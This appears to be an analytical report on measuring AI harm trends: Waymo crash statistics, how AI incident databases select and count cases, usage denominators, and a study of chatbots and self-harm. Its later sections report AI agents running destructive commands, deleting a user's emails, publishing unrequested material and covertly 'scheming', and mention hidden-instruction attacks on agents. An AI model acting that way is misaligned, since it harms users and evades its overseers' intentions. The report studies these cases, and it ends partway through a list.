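There are good reasons to leave these contacts out. If human drivers report no more than half of their crashes, their true rate is at least 8.1 per million miles, which is above Waymo's 7.45. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its total includes contacts that many people would not call a crash. The researchers would have had to judge about 203 of the 372 contacts (55%) reportable to eliminate the difference in the main result, but they judged 17% reportable. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but a reasonable change in how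 the contacts were coded would not reverse it.

Comparisons of rear-end crash rates can depend on which crashes are counted. Goodall counted every contact for both groups and found that automated test vehicles in California were struck from behind 17.2 times per million miles from 2014 to 2020, against 3.6 for human-driven cars nationally. The gap was narrower in business and industrial areas, where the human rate was 7.6. IIHS later found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, but the confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The two results can both be right because Goodall's covers minor bumps and several companies' test vehicles, most of them with a safety driver, while the IIHS figure covers more serious crashes, later years and one company.

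### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers mostly compare severe outcomes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. It found significantly lower rates than the human benchmarks for crashes with any reported injury, with an air bag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest difference was in injury crashes at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96% lower. None of the eleven crash types had a rate above the benchmark by a statistically significant margin, though the study could have missed such a difference for the rarer types.

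Waymo's website extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer with an air bag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% reduction corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. Rear-end crashes, which now account for roughly half of Waymo's injury crashes, show the smallest improvement, with injuries down 48%.

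Waymo corrects the human injury rate for underreporting but not the air bag or serious injury rates. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The choice of area affects the comparison more than this correction does. Waymo's human injury rates can be compared with the IIHS rates once the correction is removed.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | Waymo, without correction |
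|---|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 |

The two sources agree closely on Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 3.6 times the IIHS rate. IIHS averages over a large urban region, while Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. Waymo's approach probably better reflects the conditions its cars face, and it publishes the data needed to check the adjustment. But the 90% reduction it reports for San Francisco would be about 64% if measured against the IIHS rate with the same correction for underreporting.

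Waymo has an interest in these results, and its staff chose the methods. The crash data come from its mandatory reports to NHTSA. The mileage figures come from Waymo itself, and the IIHS study also used them. Waymo's crash rate in that study would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of the reported 50 million. An exaggeration of that size seems unlikely, particularly because California collects some of the same information. The IIHS study is useful independent support, although Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such comparisons.

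A cumulative rate also responds slowly to change. If injury crashes per mile had doubled for the most recent 30 million miles, Waymo's overall rate would have risen by only about 11%. The company pools results from different software versions because smaller samples give less precise estimates, but identifying a trend requires the rate for each period.

### Empty cars and average drivers

A car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Passenger trips may also differ from empty ones in route, time of day and speed. Waymo replies that its air bags deploy even when the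 car is empty, and that air bag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars do not explain most of its advantage.

Another criticism is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Comparing them with human drivers in the same cities partly answers this, but the results may not hold in snow or on rural roads. They also provide little evidence about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, and Waymo says its cars have not yet driven far enough to assess fatal crashes separately.

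The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) points out that average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so matching the average is a fairly low standard. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive, and it is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would require data on both their crashes and their mileage. Police reports often record whether a driver in a crash had been drinking, but nobody has a reliable count of the miles people drive sober.

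## How AI incident databases select their cases

Robotaxi companies must report their crashes to NHTSA. Most other harms involving AI, such as voice-cloning scams and invented legal citations, reach researchers only if somebody makes them public and somebody else adds them to a database. Totals differ widely between the main databases. By the end of July 2026, record numbers in the AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached 1618. In November, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

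### From a news story to a record

The AI Incident Database began with Google searches. Its early contributors checked the first three pages of results for usable stories. Today anyone can submit a source through a web form, and editors review it. The editors also do much of the searching. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined a March 2025 copy of the database and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The top submitters were current or former editors.

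The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five tests for admitting a case. The source must describe a specific event. It must also establish that an AI system was involved, though it need not identify which one. Without the system, the same harm probably would not have happened in much the same way. There must be harm or a credible near harm. Finally, at least one source must support the essential facts.

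Small differences can determine whether an event qualifies for a database. Editors treat it as a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and stops. A made-up citation in a private draft is not an incident, but it becomes one if a lawyer files it in court.

Editors then check whether the database already has the event. They add a later article, lawsuit or recall to the existing record as another report, and assign a new number only to a new event. They date the record by when the event happened or the harm began. If that date is unknown, they use the date of a lawsuit or news story.

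AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on people to choose its entries. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became a public repository. That origin may explain why it covers controversies as well as incidents. When *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compared the two databases, AIAAIC gave only the year of each event, which is too coarse for a monthly trend.

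The OECD uses software to select its cases. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model filters out the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify the individual articles, and the monitor lists the event under the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already listed to check whether any of them belong together.

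With so many candidates, even a small error rate can distort the total. The methodology yields around 10 incidents or hazards from 1,000 events. If the models wrongly admitted 1% of the other 990, the total would nearly double.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds no cases of its own. It uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and classify every incident by attributes such as cause, type of risk and severity of harm. MIT reports that the model's classifications match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' classifications match each other, but advises users to treat the trends as indicative. A rise that appears in both the tracker and the AIID counts as only one piece of evidence, because they contain the same incidents. The tracker's main advantage for studying trends is that software can reclassify old cases whenever the categories change, as Mylius (2025) points out in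 *Scalable AI Incident Classification*.

The tracker's charts often show shares, which can move differently from counts. From 2021 to 2025, the share of incidents that came from systems lacking capability or robustness fell, but the number of such incidents could still have risen. For example, if they had risen from 70 to 90 while the total rose from 233 to 362, their share would have fallen from 30% to 25%.

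### Why the totals disagree

Stanford HAI's yearly totals for the AIID are 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD's monitor grows much faster. It listed about 17,991 entries in late September 2026 and 18,935 around November 10, an increase of roughly 22 a day, or 8,200 a year. The OECD's methodology gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, equivalent to 3,650 and 10,950 a year.

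In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three databases, keeping only events in which AI had contributed to actual harm and merging duplicates. They counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872. The AIID had only recently passed 1,600 records, so roughly 1,200 of these probably came from AIAAIC alone. The OECD's monitor added 6,129 incidents that neither of the others had, about a third of the nearly 18,000 entries it listed at the time. Most of the rest were probably hazards, duplicates or stories in which AI had not caused harm.

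The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to show up as a separate event. A lawsuit filed a year after an accident can therefore create a duplicate entry, whereas AIID editors would add it to the existing record.

Some databases also search for incidents more thoroughly than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* used the same criteria to select incidents involving children from each database. It took 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID, so the AIID supplied fewer than 4% of them.

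### Changes that break the series

The data from the OECD's monitor has a clear break in November 2024, when a new method replaced the old one. *Event Registry data* explains that the earlier software searched English-language articles for sentences in which two named things, such as a company and its product, were involved in an AI incident. The earlier definition of an incident was also looser and included "deviations from expected performance" that had harmed nobody.

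In tests of the old software, 89% of the sentences it flagged described AI incidents, and it flagged 90% of all the sentences that described one. But 72% of the test sentences described incidents, a far higher share than in the daily news. False alarms could therefore have made up a larger share of the sentences it flagged in actual use, although the OECD had deliberately included non-incident sentences that were difficult to classify.

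The OECD is now reclassifying its older cases with the new method. Until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 mixes two definitions and two kinds of software. The method may have changed again, because around July 2026 the OECD's entries referred to the categories "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which do not appear in its published methodology.

The AIID's reported dip in 2022 is harder to interpret. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) states that the database took in fewer reports that year and attributes this to a limit in data collection, not to a fall in incidents, but gives no figures. Yet *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) announced in December 2022 that the number of indexed incidents had more than doubled during the year, to slightly over 400.

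Both accounts could be right. Chen and colleagues described reports, while McGregor and colleagues counted incidents, many of which may have happened in earlier years. If editors spend a year catching up on old cases, the database will gain many entries that year but few incidents that happened in it. In either case, the dip is poor evidence about harm.

McGregor and colleagues also introduced a rule that lowers the incident count. They defined a "variant" as an incident that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with the same causes and similar harm. Editors can group variants under the original incident instead of giving each its own number. The team wanted a way to handle the sharp rise in incidents they expected from generative AI.

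Under the 2026 guide, editors should usually not call an event a variant if they don't know which system was involved. Scammers seldom reveal which tool made a deepfake, so each deepfake scam tends to get its own incident number, while repeated failures of one chatbot can share a record. This may partly explain why generators of images, video and voices now account for about half of the incidents in MIT's tracker.

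AIID editors have also been adding records faster:

| Period | New AIID records | Average per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| June–July 2025 | over 60 | over 30 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | about 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |

Many newly added records describe older events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that editors found part of the latest batch by working through earlier coverage. Of the first 122 incidents listed, only 41 are dated within the three months when editors added them. Another 47 are dated before 2026, including 37 in 2025 and four in 2024.

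Those 37 records would raise Stanford HAI's total for 2025 by about 10%, from 362 to 399. Growth from 2024 to 2025 would rise from 55% to about 68%, because 2024 gained far fewer records. Measured growth can also fall if editors turn to an older period and add records there. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, May 2026) proposed measures for "nowcasting", which usually means estimating a current total before late reports arrive.

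The rate at which the AI Incident Database (AIID) adds incidents depends on how many editors it has as well as how many incidents occur. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) is the first in a series of posts, begun in January 2026, on the database's need for money. If a lack of money forced the editors to cut back, the number of incidents recorded could fall while harms kept rising.

Court and regulatory documents could cause a much larger jump. The AIID's guide ranks them above news articles as the main source for a new record, as long as the public can read and understand them. Nine records in the latest batch concern false citations or quotations in legal proceedings, and seven of those date from before 2026. Errors like these are easy to collect because each leaves a dated public document. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to its monitor.

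Under the AI Incident Database (AIID) guide, a collision involving an automated driving system is ordinarily an incident. If AIID editors imported the 1,021 such collisions that Mengesha and colleagues counted in NHTSA's data for 2025, the database's total for that year could rise from 362 to almost 1,400, even though the number of crashes had not changed.

### What reaches the news

Journalists' interests change over time. Robots and self-driving cars were among the main subjects of the AIID's reports from 2015 to 2018. Chen and colleagues found that coverage of self-driving cars kept growing after 2018, while coverage of robots fell sharply. ChatGPT then brought a surge of reports in 2023. Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' focus, but fewer robot accidents would produce the same pattern, and news reports alone cannot rule that out.

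Language also affects which cases a database includes, as a group of records from Kosovo shows. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there, then searched back through local coverage. The search produced about 15 of the 148 records in the latest batch, though Kosovo has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters do not show how often harm occurs. Other small countries may have had just as many cases that nobody has collected.

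Newspapers like stories with an identifiable victim, and these stories also meet the AIID's requirement for a specific event. For example, the database records a case in which scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to demand a vet's fee from a couple in Florida. It would normally put a study showing that a hiring tool disadvantaged thousands of applicants in a separate category, "issues", unless the study described identifiable cases.

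Well-known companies also dominate the data. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of them. The researchers believe the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. But these five have so many users that some concentration would remain even if every harm made the news. Securities filings do little to fill the gaps, since companies reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents in them.

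Changes in news coverage can hide a real increase in harm or create the appearance of one. Suppose a new type of scam has 100 victims in its first year and newspapers cover 20 of them. Three years later it has 2,000 victims, but the scam is no longer new and newspapers cover only 1% of cases. The database gains 20 incidents in both years, although the scam has become 20 times as common. If the number of victims had stayed at 100 but one famous case had led newspapers to cover 40 of them, the database's yearly count would have doubled.

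The OECD also charts incidents as a percentage of all AI news events. This percentage has fallen, although the OECD observes that incidents seem to be getting more attention. It partly corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it also falls when newspapers run more stories about investment or new products. Similarly, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share, which can fall even when the number of incidents in that theme grows.

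### One record for one victim or thousands

In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart. The AIID has a separate record for each crash, but only one record for an automated moderation system at Discord, a messaging platform, that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. In a count of records, the two crashes therefore have twice the weight of all the Discord bans combined.

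Editors sometimes have to record many car crashes as one incident because, as Paeth and colleagues explain, reports often group crashes together without the details needed to separate them. One AIID record, for example, covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Other harms have no obvious division into separate incidents. Another record covers YouTube's reported tendency to recommend videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result, and nobody can list everyone it affected.

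The same event can also appear in two records. Under the 2026 guide, editors can create one record for a coordinated campaign, such as an influence operation, and another for a single event within it if that event is useful on its own. Editors are told to link the two, but an analyst who simply adds up records would count the event twice.

The number of news reports attached to an incident measures media coverage rather than the number of victims. It ranged from 1 to 58 in the copy of the database that Richards and colleagues studied. Counting records is a reasonable way to estimate how many different failures the database describes. To measure total harm, a researcher would need to know how many people were affected and how badly, and the sources often lack this information.

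### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* covers AI agents, which can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Its researchers searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records by September 5, 2026. They state that their counts do not estimate incidence (how often new failures occur) or prevalence (how common failures are).

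Their data show why. The registry includes weaknesses that researchers demonstrated as well as failures that hurt someone:

| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

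Actual harm occurred in 38% of the records. If researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same low rate of harm, the figure would have been about 24%, and agents would have seemed safer because more people had searched them for flaws.

A single publisher can also affect a database's results. The registry's main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, and one security researcher's website is the leading source for 75 of them. Excluding that site's records raises the share with actual harm from 24% to 31%.

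The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. In those 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of cases involving assistants and 54% of cases involving fully autonomous systems. This gap mostly reflects how the events became public rather than the danger of autonomy, because most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations. Among attacks in the wild and safety failures, harm occurred in 6 of 7 cases involving assistants and 30 of 33 involving fully autonomous systems, though seven cases are too few for a firm comparison.

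The registry's researchers searched only in English. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for AI agents. The registry also excludes deepfakes, which the AIID includes, so the two can show opposite trends and both be accurate.

### What the databases are good for

Critics of the AIID argue that news articles rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to learn from other people's mistakes. Paeth and colleagues, who include AIID editors, accept that important facts are often missing and that some can never be recovered, but reply that uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. This is a good defence of keeping records, but AIID editors have weaker evidence than aviation investigators, who can examine wreckage and flight recorders. The editors mostly have to work with what others have published.

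The editors do not claim that the database is complete or verified. Atherton and McGregor describe it as a collection of public allegations and tell editors to distinguish these from established facts. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that no single database can cover every incident, and want databases to share their data. Atherton considers the Kosovo search worthwhile because it preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored.

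Richards and colleagues agree with the critics about technical detail but think the articles can be used to study how companies and governments respond when AI causes harm. Only 48 of the 962 incidents they examined had a tagged response from those involved. Many incidents at large technology companies drew little or no formal response, even though it was clear who was responsible. Deepfakes by unknown people seemed to prompt the strongest demand for new laws. These patterns suggest that knowing who is responsible is not enough to produce accountability, though they may not hold for incidents outside the database.

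Incident records can also reveal gaps in company disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues found that for half of the 1,901 incidents they matched, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in its securities filings, either before the incident or in the next filing. The share depends on which incidents made the news, but each case can be checked against the filings.

Safety testing may be the best use of incident records, because one well-documented failure is enough to show that a test is missing. The Agent Incident Registry compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. An agent could pass all of these tests and still fail in other ways found in the registry. The registry has 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, including agents that ran destructive commands or published things nobody had asked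 them to publish.

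## Measuring use when there is no mileage

Researchers can divide crashes by miles driven, but chatbots, image generators and software agents have no agreed equivalent. Analysts could divide incidents by users, conversations, tasks, people affected or tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). These measures can grow at very different speeds, so whether the incident rate rises or falls can depend on which one analysts use.

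### Users, conversations or tokens

In the hypothetical example below, a chatbot gains users, and each user talks to it slightly more often. Its developer also switches to a model that works through problems at length before answering, so the average conversation uses five times as many tokens.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incidents | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Users | 10 million | 15 million | +50% |
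| Conversations | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | +80% |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 9 trillion | +800% |
| Incidents per million users | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Incidents per million conversations | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Incidents per billion tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 | −80% |

All three rates are correct. The rate per user estimates a person's chance of an incident over a year, and the rate per conversation shows whether a typical exchange has become safer. The rate per token falls mainly because the model produces more text, much of which the user may never read.

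Real usage figures have similar problems, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists several of them. Models that reason at length can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a small improvement in the answer. Google's token totals include the AI built into ordinary searches. Monthly user counts treat someone who asks one question the same as someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day. Spending on AI depends on prices as well as use.

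The number of tasks is an unreliable measure of how much software agents are used, because the tasks are getting longer. The same paper estimates that the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake with each action. A task of 20 actions has a 2% chance of going wrong, and a task of 200 actions has an 18% chance. The rate per task rises ninefold, although each action is as safe as before.

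The people harmed by image generators are often not users. If customers make another million harmless holiday pictures, abuse per image falls, but the people whose faces appear in fakes are no safer. To measure the risk to schoolchildren, for example, a researcher would do better to divide the number of victims by the number of schoolchildren.

### From a count to a monitoring question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that requires analysts to state their denominator. The analyst first writes a "monitoring question" that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe (SORT). The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available.

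| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source gives the figure directly |
| 2 | The analyst combines several partial sources |
| 3 | Experts agree on a plausible range |
| 4 | The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree |

Incident databases usually provide only a minimum estimate of harm. The final result is no more certain than the weaker of the harm and use estimates.

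Comparing the growth of harm with the growth of exposure shows whether harm per unit of exposure is rising or falling. The answer places the question on one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence cannot settle either direction, the question is "unclassifiable".

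The label "Mitigating" is easy to misread, because total harm can still be growing. The paper also takes this trajectory as a sign that safeguards are working. But if millions of office workers start using a chatbot for spreadsheets, incidents per user will fall even if the chatbot's most vulnerable users are in as much danger as before.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It compares the number of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

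A language model searched the AIID for matching records, then estimated how many harmful conversations each one represented. It found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Both 2024 records describe individual suicides. Of the 12 records for 2025, six describe harm to individuals, three describe safety tests, and three are composite reports that cover many cases. Two of the composite reports account for nearly all of the increase. One is a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. If OpenAI had published a similar figure a year earlier, the 2024 total could have been very large too. OpenAI's figure is also closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, because it includes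 users who raised the subject regardless of how ChatGPT responded.

The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite reports and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These counts are too small to establish a trend. The paper's procedure requires at least three matches in each period, so the AIID's two matches for 2024 are also too few.

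The researchers therefore built their main estimate from other sources. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom roughly 18% were in the US. The researchers scaled these figures up to include other chatbots, which gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot in both years.

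They then used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate how often a chatbot responded badly. They put the share of undesired responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
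| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The classification is Mitigating, with medium confidence. Harm per conversation fell by about 44%, while the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds.

The researchers gave each harm estimate a 95% range of a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate a range of a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to Unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating. The same inputs imply a probability of about 82% that harm per conversation fell and 14% that it rose. The weights on Mitigating and Escalating are lower than these probabilities because the method moves weight to Unclassifiable when the direction is in doubt, which leaves only 68% for the named trajectories. The ranges are rough judgements, and widening the one for harm to a factor of three would raise Unclassifiable to about 49% and cut Mitigating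 to 39%.

The result depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share, averaged over the year. Errors in the number of users largely cancel out, which leaves errors in the test results. OpenAI ran the tests on "challenging" conversations, in which models probably respond badly more often than usual. It published no results for models before GPT-4o, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same time. According to the paper, OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so the assumption that other chatbots improved in step became more important.

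Yearly totals also hide a reversal. Under the researchers' assumptions, US users had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and well over 100,000 a week in July 2025, but only about 29,000 a week in December 2025. The yearly comparison shows harm rising, although the weekly number ended slightly lower than it began. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

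### When the evidence is too weak

For automated vehicles, which have crash reports and mileage estimates, the same method gives Mitigating a weight of 91%. That weight assumes an error margin of only about 10% in measured harm, which looks too narrow given that NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025.

Deliberate attacks are much harder to classify because attackers do not report their failures. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-enabled attacks on large financial organisations led to data breaches. In Verizon's annual data, breaches at large organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. About 70% of the sector's breaches had no recorded company size, and the organisations that supply the data change from year to year. No source counted the attempted attacks, so the researchers did not give an estimate.

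They also abstained on investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but the FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI. It counted about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI and gave no comparable figure for 2024. Even a complete list of victims would not give a rate, because the denominator should be the number of people scammers approached.

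An abstention can still be useful to a regulator because it shows which data are missing. In a third case, on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, the main missing figure is the number of searches by state and local police, who run most searches.

### An index of incidents and use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* addresses the much broader question of whether incidents involving generative and other advanced AI are growing faster than its use. Its incident index averages four series from 2023 to 2025: AIID incidents, lawsuits, and one set of disclosures each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The disclosures include moderation actions, banned accounts and reports of suspected child abuse material.

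The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed and business spending on access to AI models. The analysts set each series to 1 in the first year for which they had data, then averaged them, counting spending twice to balance the consumer figures.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents relative to use had fallen by about 80%. The analysts repeated the calculation, leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both AIID incidents and lawsuits, so it relied entirely on the companies' disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

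The incident index combines actual harms, harms that companies prevented, and unproven allegations. A company that bans more accounts pushes the index up even if the bans make people safer. A single policy decision can also greatly inflate the count. When OpenAI dropped a feature in 2024, it removed shared chat links in bulk. The analysts excluded those removals, which would have made that year's count of moderation actions on OpenAI's own initiative more than five times as high.

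The published sensitivity figures are also hard to reconcile with the method described. Removing one of four equally weighted series can raise their average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to about 5.03, but the paper reports 5.94 without the AIID series. The paper's treatment of missing values probably explains the difference, and may therefore also affect the main result.

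Individual pairs of series show how much depends on the denominator:

| Incidents | Use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Fall in ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIID incidents, 2023–2025 | Business spending on AI models | about 2× | 25× | 91% |
| Lawsuits, 2023–2025 | Business spending on AI models | about 3× | 25× | 88% |
| OpenAI moderation actions and reports, 2024–2025 | ChatGPT messages | 5.1× | 5.8× | 12.5% |

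The first pair is a poor match because most incidents in the index involve consumers, and a bank that spends more on coding tools does not increase the risk of a deepfake scam. The third pair is better matched because both figures come from the same company's service, but it covers only one year. Better detection may also explain some of the growth in moderation actions. The evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents is fairly good, but the 80% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much safer AI has become.

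The ratio also gives every incident the same weight. If the average incident had become five times as harmful, an 80% fall in incidents per use would leave harm per use unchanged. The paper cites signs that the worst cases are becoming more serious, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025, but a few extreme cases do not show how average harm has changed.

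### Reports of scheming on X

Some researchers have tried to adjust for public attention instead of use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counted public reports of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. It also included related behaviour that was either covert or contrary to those intentions, but not both.

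One study of AI scheming drew on 3,391,950 posts from X, formerly Twitter, published between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI alongside a term for scheming or an alarmed reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. One language model screened out most of the irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A second scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. This step was important because a single case of an agent deleting a user's emails had generated 112 posts.

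The researchers compared the growth in incidents with two measures of how much people were discussing the subject:

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |

Growing discussion of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the comparison does not adjust for how much people used AI agents, and companies released several new agent products during those five months. Users may also have become more likely to post a screenshot when an agent misbehaved. If use tripled and the share of incidents that people posted rose by 63%, the count would grow 4.9-fold even if the risk per use stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate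 these causes.

Merging duplicates does not remove every effect of publicity either. A famous case can prompt other people to post about their own, and those posts count as new incidents. The count is also sensitive to the scoring threshold, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. If users had begun to attach clearer screenshots, many cases that would once have scored 4 could have entered the count. The researchers tested the scoring model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. This supports the scores in general, but such a small test could easily miss a gradual change in the evidence people post. The sample also comes from one platform, whose users include many technology professionals.

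The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where the researchers work, has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented this as a sharp rise, but the July figure averages 9.9 incidents a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last 32 days of the original study. The observatory's definition of an incident, as given by Eastern Eye, matches the study's. If the collection and scoring also stayed the same, reports in July returned to their February and March level after a much quieter June.

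The July total has since become a single entry in another database, the OECD's monitor. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 incidents. Counting entries would add one to the year's total, but estimating the number of events behind each entry could add more than 300 and count twice any that the monitor had already listed separately.

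## New laws that require AI incident reports

Most counts of AI harms have relied on news stories, social media posts and what companies choose to disclose. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the state. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The EU has one reporting duty in force and has postponed another. Each duty creates a new data series, and several will contain breaks almost from the start.

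### What each law covers

The three state laws use the same definition. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results.
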